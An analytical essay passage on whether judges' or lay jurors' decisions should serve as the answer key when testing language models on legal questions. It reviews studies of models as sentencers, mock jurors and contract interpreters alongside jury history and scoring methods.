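
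A model that passes this test is sure to be closer to the correct sentence only if the judges' average is about right. Perry and colleagues argue that it must be closer to any plausible correct sentence, but if the right sentence in the example is 4 years, the five judges are wrong by 2.4 years on average and the model by 3.5. Averaging helps to cancel individual judges' mistakes, but it keeps any mistake they share, such as a habit of sentencing one kind of offence too harshly.

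A panel of judges would also do better than a single judge on this measure, because averaging their sentences would narrow the spread, as it would for jurors' damages awards. A language model has learned from the writing of many people, so a small panel might be a fairer comparison for it than a single judge.

The comparison of the spread of sentences has a similar problem. The judges' sentences came from 123 different people, while repeated answers from GPT all come from the same system. A single judge who sentenced the same man a hundred times, forgetting each time, might be quite consistent too. Consistency is still worth having, and a court that used one model for everyone would probably achieve it. But a model that always gave 6 years would also be perfectly consistent, and two cases are too few to show whether a model gives longer sentences for worse crimes.

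### Models as mock jurors

In 2023 Fraser and colleagues published an experiment in which mock jurors read an eight-page trial transcript about a sexual assault. The jurors were 752 university students, according to Briefly's *Can AI Jurors Perform Better than Humans?*. The case had 24 versions, which varied the defendant's race (Black or White), his job (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers (one or five) and the time between the event and the report (5, 20 or 35 years).

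In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) gave the same 24 versions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. Each model judged each version 32 times, giving 2,304 verdicts in total. The researchers compared the models' pattern of decisions with the students', without setting a correct answer.

| | Students | Models |
|---|---|---|
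| Average estimated probability of guilt | 58.8% | 63.6% |
| Verdicts of guilty | 49% | 21% |
| Standard deviation of the estimates, in points | 22 to 32 | 3 to 12 |

The models gave higher estimates of the probability that the defendant was guilty than the students did, but convicted him less than half as often, so they evidently applied a higher standard of proof. If the estimates in each group roughly follow a bell curve and its members all convict above the same fixed probability of guilt, the figures imply a threshold of about 74% for the models and 60% for the students. A 74% threshold treats a wrongful conviction as nearly three times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and a 60% threshold as one and a half times as bad. The models were more cautious than the students, but both thresholds are well below the 90% that lawyers usually associate with proof beyond reasonable doubt.

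The models behind this average differed greatly. Claude's estimates of guilt hardly moved from 62%, and it almost never convicted, so the two OpenAI models must have convicted about 30% of the time. The article says that the models' verdicts did not differ significantly, but its regression tables put Claude's odds of convicting at only one or two per cent of o1's. Claude's average estimate of guilt was slightly higher than the students', yet half the students convicted. A model will acquit almost everyone if its estimates vary this little and nearly all fall just below its threshold for convicting. Comparing only average estimates of guilt would have made Claude look very close to the students.

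The models also responded to details of the case. The number of accusers mattered most. The odds of a guilty verdict were 18 times as high with five accusers as with one, which works out at roughly 39% guilty verdicts compared with 3%. The odds were also 1.6 times as high for White defendants as for Black ones, 1.25 times as high for the dentist as for the landscaper, and 1.6 times as high when the report came after 5 years as when it came after 35.

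Like the models, the students were harsher on White defendants and on men with several accusers, but the delay made little difference to them. A model that treats White defendants more harshly matches the students, so it would score better if they were the reference standard. But the defendant's race should not affect the verdict, and by that standard both the models and the students did badly.

How the question was asked also changed the result. Sun and colleagues showed the models pairs of transcripts that differed in one detail and asked which man was more likely to be guilty. GPT-4o showed no significant preference by race. o1 consistently picked the lower-status man, although the models had convicted the higher-status man slightly more often when shown the cases separately. Claude mostly refused to choose. A model's answer to a direct comparison is therefore a poor guide to how it will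 decide a single case.

The 49% describes individual students, but real jurors deliberate before they reach a verdict. In the single trial that Simon and Mahan used, deliberation reduced the share of jurors voting guilty by 19 percentage points. The same drop would have taken the students to 30%, about the same as the two OpenAI models. These students might have shifted less, but a model that is more lenient than individual mock jurors might still be about as lenient as juries.

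UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* describes a mock trial at the University of North Carolina in October 2025 in which three chatbots deliberated. The case was modelled on a real one that the law professor Joseph Kennedy had defended, in which a judge quickly found a juvenile guilty of robbery and an appeal court upheld the decision. The prosecution argued that a 17-year-old had helped commit the robbery by standing where he did. The defence replied that being there didn't prove he shared the others' intent. Law students argued the case live while ChatGPT, Claude and Grok received the testimony as text. After several rounds of discussion, all three chatbots voted to acquit.

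The chatbots were wrong if the judge's verdict is the standard. No human jury heard the case, so nobody knows whether one would have agreed with them, but an acquittal would not have been surprising. In the 1950s trials, juries acquitted in about a fifth of the cases in which the judge would have convicted. The chatbots' reason was a legal one, that the prosecution had failed to prove intent. Eisha Jain, a law professor on the panel that discussed the verdict, doubted that an AI system would ever ask why this was a criminal case, according to UNC School of Law. Some of the jurors in Leroy Reed's trial had wondered why his case was a criminal one.

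### Standing in for the public

Some companies already sell simulated juries to trial lawyers, who want to know how particular kinds of people will react to their evidence. Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, tested whether language models can predict those reactions. They first asked the models to invent realistic jurors, but the results included a 102-year-old who was both a marine biologist and a DJ, and Michael Scott, the manager in the television comedy *The Office*. They then recruited hundreds of people to rate how incriminating four pieces of evidence were, from 0 to 10, and asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 to imitate those people based on their demographic profiles.

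GPT-4.1's ratings were wrong by 2.52 points on average, Gemini's by 2.93 and Claude's by 3.36. Human participants differed from their own group's mean by an average of 2.03 points. Harrington and Stillwell conclude that all three models did worse than people.

However, the 2.03 has the same flaw as the judges' average sentence. A program that ignored the profiles and gave everyone the group's mean rating would have that error, but it would need to know the mean already. A fairer comparison would be how well one real juror's rating predicts another's. If the ratings have a bell-shaped spread, two randomly chosen people will differ by about 2.03 × √2, or 2.9 points. By that measure, GPT-4.1 did better than a randomly chosen juror, Gemini did about as well, and only Claude did clearly worse.

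The direction of the errors is stronger evidence against the models. Claude rated the evidence 2.34 points too low on average, and Gemini rated it 0.81 points too high. A lawyer who tested a case on Claude would greatly underestimate how damaging real jurors would find the evidence. Some models were also less accurate when they imitated people who were poor, less educated, Black or Hispanic. Harrington and Stillwell then trained an open-source model on their participants' answers and report that it became considerably more accurate.

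Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked simpler questions, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat or how long a typical traffic stop should take, and did not give the models anyone to imitate. They put 25 such questions to 500 people, asking half for the reasonable amount and half for the ideal amount. They also asked 26 models from 2024 and 2025 for the reasonable amount, 20 times each. American law often applies a reasonableness standard to questions like these, and lay opinion is relevant to most of them, so there is a good case for using the public's answers as the reference standard.

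Patel and colleagues judge that the models broadly tracked human opinion. On many questions they did, but the overall pattern of answers differed significantly on 23 of the 25. Some of the medians were far apart:

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government may detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks a defendant waits for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Months a former employee may not work for a competitor | 6 | 12 |
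| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |

Patel and colleagues see a tendency in the models to favour the government and corporations, though they caution that they did not design the questions to test for it. Some of the differences may have a more ordinary explanation. American immigration law gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final removal order, and the models may simply have repeated that number. A panel of immigration judges might also have said 90. In that case, whether the models' answer was correct or badly wrong would depend on whether the judges or the public were the standard.

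The models also agreed with one another more than people did. Nearly all their answers on the landlord's notice were 24 hours, the legal minimum in some American states, whereas people gave a range. On immigrant detention, however, the models' answers varied more than people's. Patel and colleagues say that the models treated a standard as if it were a rule. Some of the variation in people's answers may come from carelessness, but some reflects real disagreement about what is reasonable, which a jury's twelve members bring to their deliberations.

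The models' answers were slightly more similar to those of men, White people, people over 45 and graduates than to those of people outside each group. Even the largest of these four gaps was tiny. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models scored 0.71 with graduates and 0.69 with people who had less education. The gaps are statistically significant, but the test relied on thousands of simulated pairings of models and people, and adding more pairings will make almost any gap significant. The possibility that models' answers match some groups better than others still deserves a larger study, because a model that reflects the views of only part of the community would be a poor substitute for a jury.

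Carissa Chen sent more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to test whether they read legal texts as an "ordinary reader" would. Some judges interpret a statute or contract by asking how such a reader would understand it. According to a professor quoted by Harvard Law School, her research showed that models do not yet interpret texts as people do.

### A question with a known answer

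Researchers don't need judges or lay people as the reference standard when they already know the answer. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real signed contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, described a situation in which it would matter, and asked readers to predict what it said. Courts do something similar when a contract doesn't cover what has happened.

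Lay people were right about half the time, twice as often as they would have been by guessing. Law students did slightly better, experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time, and the language models were right 88% of the time. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work, and a third from the wording of the particular contract. When the parties had agreed to something unusual, the models' accuracy fell to about 60%, but they still did better than any human group.

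Scoring the models against the lawyers would have given a very different impression. Judging by the success rate for guessing, each question had about four possible answers. If the models' and lawyers' mistakes were unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong answers, a model that was right 88% of the time would have matched the lawyers in only about 54% of cases. A reader might have concluded from that score that the model was not ready to advise anyone.

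The experiment worked because what the parties wrote is a matter of fact. There is no hidden document to check when the question is whether the force in a bar fight was reasonable or whether Leroy Reed deserved a conviction, so tests on those questions still need a human reference standard.

The most direct test would be to give a model the records of real jury trials and compare its verdicts with both the juries' verdicts and the judges' hypothetical ones. No such study seems to exist. Katz and Zamir come closest, because they compared the same models with both lay people and legal professionals, but they used short written cases with no jury verdicts. The American questionnaire studies recorded verdicts from both judge and jury, but they preserved only a summary of each case, not the testimony a model would need. No published comparison with judges or mock jurors seems to cover a model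 released in 2026, so newer models may be more or less rigid than those already tested.

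## Arguments for judges, for juries and for using both

Courts need someone with the authority to end a dispute, and many of the best arguments for judges or juries concern that authority. These arguments may justify letting a judge or jury decide a case without showing that a language model should give the same answer, which is what a researcher scoring the model needs to know.

### The case for judges

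Judges know the rules and have a lot of practice applying them. In Simon and Mahan's survey, they understood the civil standard of proof much better than jurors did. Judges have also heard many cases about bar fights, so they can tell whether a particular fight was unusually vicious, while most jurors have nothing to compare it with.

Judges also often have to explain their decisions. *Judicial Perspectives on the Jury* (Azcarate, Bibas and colleagues, 2025) presents four judges' views on juries. One of them, Paul Friedman, heard a twenty-day civil trial without a jury during the pandemic and was still working on the opinion in October 2024. This is slow work for a judge but useful to researchers, because written findings separate what the judge thinks happened from the legal rule and its application. Suppose a court acquits a man because it disbelieves a witness, and a model acquits him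 because it has misread the statute. If the answer key contains only a jury's "not guilty", the model gets full marks, whereas written findings would expose its mistake.

A higher court can correct a judge's legal errors, and its ruling then guides later cases. Civil juries give no reasons and set no precedent. Solomon (2012), in *The Political Puzzle of the Civil Jury*, considers this a significant drawback of letting them settle moral questions, because it makes it harder to treat like cases alike. Consistency matters at least as much for a model as for a court, because a model that many people consult will be given the same kind of case repeatedly.

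None of this makes judges authorities on what is reasonable or blameworthy. They are a narrow group by education and income, and in some places by race, and they can mistake their own reaction for everybody's. Lahav's *The Jury and Participatory Democracy* gives the example of *Scott v. Harris* (2007), in which a police officer ended a chase by ramming a speeding car from behind. The crash paralysed the driver, who sued, and the question was whether the officer had acted reasonably. After watching the police video, eight Supreme Court Justices thought no reasonable juror could side with the driver, so the case never reached a jury. Dan Kahan and colleagues later showed the video to 1,350 Americans. Most agreed with the Justices, but a substantial minority did not, and Black and poorer viewers were more likely to disagree.

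Solomon thinks judges could do better than this at finding out what a community considers reasonable. They could look at custom, regulations and market information, and their decisions would be more consistent than those of juries. A judge who had to say how much notice a landlord should give could check what leases usually provide. But custom shows only what people do, and they may all be doing it carelessly. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, tugboats lost their cargo in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Hardly any tugs carried radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to take a precaution. That was surely the right result, but Hand relied on his own sense of what care requires, which a narrow social background might distort.

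### Community conscience in the Supreme Court

People who want juries to be the standard often appeal to community conscience. Three American decisions did much to shape that idea in law, but they support it less directly than the phrase suggests.

The first is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Duncan v. Louisiana* (1968). Gary Duncan, 19, was driving along a Louisiana highway when he saw two younger cousins talking with four white boys. The cousins were Black, had recently moved to a formerly all-white school, and had reported racial incidents there. Duncan stopped and got his cousins into his car. The white witnesses testified that he had slapped one boy on the elbow, while Duncan and his cousins said he had only touched the boy. State law gave Duncan no right to a jury, so a judge decided whom to believe, convicted him, and sentenced him to 60 days in prison and a $150 fine.

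The Court held that he should have had a jury because the crime carried up to two years in prison. Its main reason was distrust of power. A jury protects the accused against an overzealous prosecutor and against "the compliant, biased, or eccentric judge". Farrell and Givelber observe that the Court did not rest its decision on juries being better than judges at finding facts. It did cite *The American Jury* to show that juries are competent, but it also conceded that a fair criminal process without juries was easy to imagine, and it declined to call trials before a judge alone unfair. (A jury from that parish in 1966 might not have helped Duncan much. In the end federal courts stopped the parish from trying him again, because they considered the prosecution harassment.)

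Lahav similarly argues that the best reason for juries is "that citizens are the ones making these decisions", not that they decide better. Jury service gives ordinary people a share of public power and shows respect for them, even if juries and judges always agree. Both arguments are good reasons to have juries, but neither is a reason for a researcher to use jury verdicts as the standard for a model's judgment, because a model that copies a jury doesn't give citizens a say or restrain officials.

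The U.S. Supreme Court's *Witherspoon v. Illinois* (1968), decided two weeks after *Duncan*, comes closer to treating a jury's answer as valuable in itself. A jury had convicted William Witherspoon of murder and sentenced him to death. Before the trial, the prosecution had removed 47 potential jurors, nearly half of those called, because they had doubts about capital punishment. Only five of them had said they would never vote for it. The Court overturned the death sentence because a jury choosing between life and death must "express the conscience of the community", and it reasoned that a jury without any doubters could speak only for a minority.

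Witherspoon's conviction stood, however. The Court applied the phrase to the choice of punishment, where Illinois law gave jurors no rule to follow. On guilt, where there was a rule, it found the evidence of bias too fragmentary. That evidence included an unpublished draft by Hans Zeisel. The case therefore supports lay people as a standard for questions the law leaves open, but it is little help in deciding whether a jury should depart from a law that settles the question.

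The opinion also shows how quickly the moral answers used to grade a model can go out of date. To establish that the jury spoke for a minority, the Court cited a 1966 poll in which 42% of Americans favoured the death penalty for murderers and 47% opposed it. In 1960, when Witherspoon was tried, 51% had favoured it and 36% had opposed it.

The third case, *Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975), was about who gets called for jury service. Women made up 53% of the people eligible in Taylor's district, but none were in the group from which his jury came. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this group must be a fair cross-section of the community, and it let Taylor challenge the exclusion of women even though he was a man. It did not require each jury of twelve to mirror the community, which would be impossible.

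One jury is a small sample of a community, so it can differ from that community by chance. In *Duren v. Missouri* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an all-male jury chosen from a panel of 53 people, five of them women. If twelve jurors had been drawn from that panel at random, the chance of drawing no women would have been about 26%. Similarly, a group that makes up a tenth of a town will be missing from about 28% of randomly drawn juries there (0.9 to the power of 12). A researcher who wants to know what the community thinks needs many juries or a large survey, and needs to keep the spread of answers as well as the majority.

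### The case for juries

Twelve people together know more than one person does. If one adult in twenty has worked with the kind of machine that injured a plaintiff, there is a 46% chance that at least one of the twelve jurors has, compared with 5% for a judge. *The Civil Jury as a Political Institution* (Solomon and Hannaford-Agor, 2014) describes research by Diamond, Rose and Murphy, who found that a significant number of jurors have expertise in the subject of their case. These jurors were generally less likely than others to take a one-sided view of the evidence.

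Deliberation can also make people more careful. In a 2006 experiment, the psychologist Samuel Sommers showed mock juries of six a trial with a Black defendant. Some juries were all white, and others had four white and two Black members. The mixed juries discussed more of the facts, and their white members made fewer factual mistakes than members of the all-white juries. Part of the difference appeared before anyone had spoken, so people may prepare better when they expect to meet other views.

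Jurors have a stronger reason to pay attention than people who answer a poll. Somin's *Jury Ignorance and Political Ignorance* compares jurors with voters. A single voter has perhaps one chance in sixty million of deciding a presidential election, and so has little reason to study the issues in order to affect the result. When the verdict must be unanimous, any juror can change the outcome. Jurors must also listen to both sides, which voters rarely do. Somin's argument implies that jurors' opinions are better evidence of a community's considered view than survey answers are, though he thinks juries do badly in unusually complex cases.

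The law professor Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley defended lay judgment without relying on juries. For *Justice, Liability, and Blame* (1995), they gave members of the public short stories about crimes, asked how much punishment the person in each story deserved, and compared the answers with the Model Penal Code, a draft that many American states used when they rewrote their criminal laws. The Code generally punishes an attempted crime as severely as a completed one, but the participants thought attempts deserved clearly less.

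*The Utility of Desert* (1997) argues that gaps like this are harmful. Most people obey the law because they think it is right or because they care what friends and neighbours think, and only occasionally because they have weighed the penalty. A law that regularly punishes people whom the community considers blameless loses moral credibility, and people are then less inclined to follow it when they don't know for themselves what is right. The paper concludes that criminal law should follow shared intuitions of justice.

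Researchers disagree about how far people share these intuitions. In 2007 Robinson and Robert Kurzban asked people to rank 24 descriptions of theft, violence and similar wrongs by seriousness, and the rankings were nearly identical. Agreement was much weaker for matters such as drugs. Kahan, Donald Braman and David Hoffman objected that people who all condemn theft and assault can still disagree about whether a particular act counts as theft or assault, depending on how they see the people involved. The evidence that unpopular laws reduce obedience is also fairly weak. Janice Nadler found in 2005 that people who had read about laws they thought unjust said they would be more willing to break unrelated laws, but people may not act as they say they will on a questionnaire.

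Robinson and Darley's argument is still the most useful for a researcher, because it depends on what lay people answer and not on who holds power. But it favours surveys of the public at least as much as jury verdicts, because they wanted legislators to write shared intuitions into the criminal code, which professional judges could then apply.

Juries are also a safeguard when legislators don't listen. In 1735 a New York jury acquitted the printer John Peter Zenger of seditious libel. His lawyer had admitted that Zenger printed the attacks on the governor, and the law did not then accept truth as a defence. In the 1850s some northern juries refused to convict people who had helped others escape from slavery. *The Survival of the Jury* (Lerner, 2025) notes that, more recently, the law professor Paul Butler has argued that Black jurors may legitimately consider race when they refuse to convict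 Black defendants. He was thinking mainly of non-violent crimes such as drug possession, and believed jurors should convict in murder cases.

Jury nullification is easier to defend because it is limited. A jury can use it to acquit a defendant but not to convict one, since a judge can throw out a conviction that the evidence doesn't support. The verdict also sets no precedent for later cases.

### What counts against juries

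Most objections to juries concern how they work in practice. Elrod, another judge on the panel with Azcarate, complains that instructions and questions for the jury can run to twenty, thirty or forty pages, and that jurors may get confused and give inconsistent answers. In England, Cheryl Thomas tested 797 jurors at three courts for *Are Juries Fair?* (2010). After hearing a judge explain the law in a simulated trial, only 31% fully understood the explanation in the terms the judge had used. A written summary raised this to 48%, so more than half still did not fully understand it.

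Juries that misunderstand their instructions may still reach sensible verdicts, because jurors can correct one another and the right verdict may not depend on the details of the instructions. The questionnaire studies found little sign that confusion explained why juries disagreed with judges. But a verdict from jurors who misunderstood the instructions is poor evidence of what the law requires, even when the verdict is right.

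Lawyers also filter the jury. In many American courts, each side may use peremptory challenges to remove a number of potential jurors without giving a reason. According to Lerner, the legal scholar Anna Offit argues that lawyers use these challenges to get a jury that favours their side, and that current practice is "more likely to introduce partiality than to dispense with it". For death-penalty trials, the U.S. Supreme Court also allowed a further filter in *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986). People can be removed before the jury considers guilt if their opposition to the death penalty would substantially impair their work as jurors on the sentence, so they have no say on guilt either. England has abolished peremptory challenges and picks juries quickly, so this objection is much weaker there.

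The most serious objection is that some juries have acquitted out of prejudice. In 1955 two white men, Roy Bryant and J.W. Milam, stood trial in Mississippi for murdering Emmett Till, a Black fourteen-year-old. Twelve white men acquitted them after about an hour. Safe from a second trial, both men admitted the killing to a magazine a few months later. In 1964 two all-white Mississippi juries failed to agree on whether Byron De La Beckwith had murdered the civil rights leader Medgar Evers. A third jury convicted him in 1994. Anyone who cites Zenger to defend nullification has to accept that the same power freed Bryant and Milam.

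Defenders of juries can point out that these juries did not represent their communities, because officials kept Black residents off them. *Taylor* is part of the remedy. But a perfect cross-section of a prejudiced county would still include many prejudiced people, and one fair-minded juror can prevent an acquittal but not secure a conviction. Defenders can also reply that judges might have done no better, since white voters elected them.

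If jury verdicts are the standard for scoring a model, the Mississippi verdicts raise a problem that better jury selection can't solve. A model scored against them would have earned marks for acquitting white men who killed Black people. Any decent researcher would throw those verdicts out, but that means applying a moral standard that didn't come from the juries, so community conscience can't be the final authority.

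It is also unclear which community a jury speaks for. Lahav mentions the trial of the police officers who were caught on video beating Rodney King. The court moved the trial from Los Angeles to a largely white suburb in the next county, and in 1992 a jury with no Black members acquitted the officers of nearly every charge. The following year a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted two of them of violating King's civil rights. The charges and some of the evidence differed, so the location may not fully explain the different verdicts. But a judge had chosen the community whose conscience counted in 1992, and had chosen it for the convenience of the trial. A model has users in many countries and no obvious local community from which to draw a jury.

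### Dividing the questions

If judges are better at rules and lay people have a better claim to say what is blameworthy, a researcher could use judges as the standard for whether someone applied a rule correctly, and lay people as the standard for evaluative words such as "reasonable" and "dishonest". Neither would be enough alone for disputed facts, since a judge and jury who hear the same lying witness may both believe him.

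In a jury trial, courts leave disputed facts to the jury. This makes sense because a court must have an answer by the end of the trial. A researcher, however, can leave out a case whose facts nobody knows.

Each of three common kinds of case contains all three sorts of question:

| | Applying a rule: judges | Evaluating conduct: lay people | Disputed fact: neither alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Is it a defence in itself that she meant to pay the money back? | Was taking it dishonest? | Did she write the IOU before or after her boss noticed? |
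| Self-defence | Did he have to retreat if he safely could? | Was the force reasonable? | Who swung first? |
| Negligence | Does breaking a safety law count as negligence in itself? | Was she driving as carefully as one should? | Was the light red? |

The theft column shows why experts are needed to apply legal rules. In the English case *R v Velumyl* (1989), a manager took £1,050 from the company safe and expected to put the same sum back after the weekend. Theft requires an intention to deprive the owner permanently, and the court held that he had this intention because he would have returned different banknotes. Most people would probably assume he didn't, so an answer key based on laypeople's judgments would get the case wrong.

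The second legal condition, though, is dishonesty. In *R v Feely* (1973), a judge had told the jury that it made no difference whether the manager of a betting shop had meant to repay the £30 he took from the safe. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the jury should have decided whether he had been dishonest. So the intention to repay matters very little to the first condition but may be decisive for the second. A test with only the question "Is he guilty of theft?" would mix the two conditions, and no single group would be the right standard for the answer.

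In self-defence cases, the line between fact and evaluation is harder to draw. In 1984 Bernhard Goetz shot four Black teenagers on the New York subway after one of them asked him for five dollars. He said he believed they were about to rob him. The jury acquitted him of attempted murder and convicted him only of having an illegal gun. What he believed is a question of fact. Whether the belief was *reasonable* is partly a question of evaluation, but it also depends on how likely a robbery was, and people's guesses about that may depend on race. If lay people set the standard for reasonable fear, the standard will include their prejudices.

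The case for lay people looks strongest in negligence. Penney Azcarate, a Virginia judge, thinks civil juries are "really good at determining liability and negligence", though she adds that they struggle with damages, because jurors want a formula and there isn't one. She had agreed to take part in a symposium about saving the jury, so she may like juries more than most judges do. But courts sometimes turn a question about reasonable care into a rule. In 1927 Justice Holmes wrote that a driver who can't be sure whether a train is coming must stop and, if necessary, get out and look. The Supreme Court backed away from this in 1934, when Justice Cardozo pointed out that getting out might be dangerous, or useless because the train could arrive while the driver was walking back.

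Holmes's rule gave judges a clear answer that was often foolish, which counts against Solomon's hope that judges could define reasonable care themselves. Some such rules do work, such as speed limits. So lay people may decide a question in one decade and judges may decide it in the next, and a researcher would need to attach a date and a place to each label.

Using both also requires someone to decide which questions go to judges and which go to juries. In *Scott v. Harris*, the Justices took the question of reasonable force away from the jury by deciding that it had only one possible answer. A researcher who labels test questions could do the same without noticing.

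Jury verdicts are especially risky as evidence about facts, because juries sometimes misstate a fact on purpose. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house was punishable by death. Juries that thought this too harsh would find that the goods were worth 39 shillings, even if they were worth much more. Judge Stephanos Bibas reminded the other judges on Azcarate's panel that Blackstone called this "pious perjury". This was humane, but a model that took those verdicts as fact would learn the wrong prices for the goods.

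### Reporting two scores

A researcher could apply this division by labelling each test question as one of rule, evaluation or fact before seeing any model's answers. Two people could label the questions independently and put any they disagreed on in a separate mixed group. The size of that group would show how well the division works. For questions of fact, the researcher could use only cases where the truth was established by other means, as Arbel and Hoffman did with their hidden contract terms.

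Many questions will still have an answer from judges and another from lay people. In that case it is best to report the score against each, along with how often the two groups disagreed. For yes-or-no questions these three numbers contain more than they seem to. Let *d* be the share of questions on which judges and lay people disagree. Let *a* be how often the model matches them when they agree, and *j* how often it sides with the judges when they don't. Then

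score against judges = (1 − *d*)*a* + *dj*,

score against lay people = (1 − *d*)*a* + *d*(1 − *j*).

Suppose that the two groups disagree on 20% of the questions, and a model scores 90% against judges and 82% against lay people. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.08 = 0.2 × (2*j* − 1), so *j*, the share of disputed questions on which the model sides with the judges, is 70%. Substituting this into either equation gives 95% for *a*, the model's accuracy on the questions where the groups agree. The model is therefore reliable on undisputed questions and clearly leans towards the judges on disputed ones. Averaging the two scores to 86% would not show either pattern.

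However, *j* is based on few cases. If the test has 200 questions, judges and lay people disagree on only 40, so the margin of error on the 70% is about 14 percentage points. A researcher who wants to know which side a model takes should therefore collect extra questions on which the two groups disagree, and report the results on those separately so that they don't distort the overall score.

Questions that divide lay people need similar care. If 95 people in 100 think a man's use of force was reasonable, a model that calls it unreasonable disagrees with nearly all of the community, but if only 55 do, the model agrees with a large minority. Reporting the split alongside the majority answer takes no extra work and keeps a close vote from looking like a consensus.

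### Choosing the jurors

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), an early proposal for handling such splits, used the jury as its model. It addressed tasks such as deciding whether an online comment is toxic. Developers usually ask several people to label each comment and then train a system on the majority's label, which discards the minority's views even if they are the people the comment insults.

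Jury learning keeps each person's labels separate. The system learns to predict how each labeller in the dataset would rate a new comment. The user then chooses the makeup of the jury, for example by giving six of twelve seats to women and four to Black labellers. The system draws labellers at random to fit that description, predicts each one's rating and takes the average. It repeats the draw many times, and its final answer is the median of those averages. The user can see how the jurors differed and what another jury would have decided. Gordon and colleagues asked people with experience of moderating online discussions to choose juries, and those juries changed the result for 14% of comments.

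Every system trained on human labels favors some people's views over others', and the great merit of this method is that the user has to say openly whose. But the user can also get a chosen answer by picking the jurors, a power the prosecution had in Witherspoon's trial. A company that wanted to keep a certain kind of comment could look for a jury that liked it. Publishing the jury's composition or fixing it in advance would discourage this.

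These jurors don't deliberate, either; the system predicts twelve separate opinions and averages them. Deliberation moved Simon and Mahan's jurors sharply towards acquittal, and jury learning would have missed that shift. This hardly matters for online comments, but a legal version would predict the jurors' average opinion before deliberation rather than their verdict.

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues distinguished between models that present the whole range of reasonable answers, models that users can steer towards a particular group's view, and models whose answers vary in the same proportions as a population's. Jury learning is closest to the steerable kind. For the PRISM project (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues collected the opinions of 1,500 people from 75 countries on conversations with language models, and recorded who held which opinion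 so that researchers could compare groups. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga and colleagues used "judge" and "jury" to mean language models that grade other models' answers. A panel of such models may be cheap and fairly consistent, but it has no claim to represent any community.

### Using law to set standards for AI

Other researchers would start from law instead of opinion. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should build AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) to refuse to break the law, especially when they work for a government. A dictator needs officials who will carry out illegal orders, and human officials sometimes refuse. AI agents that obeyed every order would remove that protection.

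This proposal and jury nullification are both meant to restrain the state, but an official who refuses an illegal order is following the law, while a jury that acquits a guilty man is setting it aside. A model that strictly follows the law would protect people from a government that breaks its own laws, but not from one that has passed cruel laws.

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), Kolt, Caputo and colleagues suggest more broadly that AI systems could comply with legal rules, borrow lawyers' methods of interpretation, and use legal concepts as models for solving problems of trust and cooperation. One attraction of legal rules is that they come from a public process that people can vote in and challenge, whereas a company writes its own instructions for its model. Lay surveys also lack such a process. But much wrong conduct is legal, so the law can be only part of a moral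 standard.

Rules also need someone to interpret them. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He and colleagues point out that the written principles developers give their models are often ambiguous, and that different readings lead to different decisions. Courts limit this problem through appeals and accepted methods of interpretation. He and colleagues tried two substitutes, rewriting ambiguous principles and telling the model how to interpret them, and both made judgments more consistent. Consistency is a judge's main advantage, but giving it to a model doesn't show that the public would accept the model's answers.

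Lay people can also help write a model's rules. In a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a model, and then trained one on the result. The participants acted more like legislators than jurors, because they voted on general principles without hearing about any particular person. Somin would see that as a drawback, because he doubts that jury-like bodies can handle broad policy. He thinks jurors do well largely because they decide one narrow case after hearing evidence from both sides. The Tasmanian jurors lend his view some support, since they thought courts too soft in general but often preferred a lighter sentence than the judge's for the offender they had seen.

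### From one jury to millions of users

Even someone who thinks Leroy Reed's jury did the right thing might not want a model to do the same. If 1,000 people like Reed stood trial and one jury in ten acquitted out of conscience, about 100 would go free. If a single model decided every case and always gave the same answer, either all 1,000 would go free or none would. Freeing all of them would amount to repealing the law, which is a legislature's job. A developer could make the model acquit at random in a tenth of the cases, but it would then treat identical defendants differently for no reason.

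A model that never departs from the law has the same problem, because it would remove the 100 acquittals just as the lenient model would remove the 900 convictions. Posner and Saran similarly criticized GPT-4o for its formalism. No setting is neutral, so anyone who builds a model that many courts or officials rely on has made a policy decision about mercy.

Jurors also work under limits that a model lacks. They hear one case, with lawyers on both sides. A defendant can't try out different appeals for sympathy on the same jury, but a user can keep rewording a request until a model complies. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Duncan* that American criminal procedure had developed in reliance on jury trial. The judge can exclude evidence that might inflame the jurors and can overturn a baseless conviction, and the public can watch. Because of these safeguards, letting a jury depart from the law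 is safer than giving a model the same freedom.

A widely used model could also change the opinions it was meant to reflect. Solomon, citing Robinson and Darley, says that community norms arise partly from how the authorities enforce the criminal law. If millions of people ask a model what is reasonable, its answers may shape what they consider reasonable, and the next survey would then show that the public agrees with the model. Judges can influence public opinion too, but no single judge talks to that many people. Researchers could guard against this by keeping laypeople's answers from before such models were common, although those would gradually go out of date, as the 1960 poll on the death penalty did.

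Most of these dangers arise when a model decides cases or acts on its own judgment, and they are much smaller if it only advises. If someone asked about Reed, a model could say that he was guilty under the statute, add that many people would want to acquit him because he was harmless and barely understood the law, and leave the decision to a court. A jury can't give both parts of that answer, because its verdict is only one or two words. A researcher could score the first part against judges and the second against lay people.
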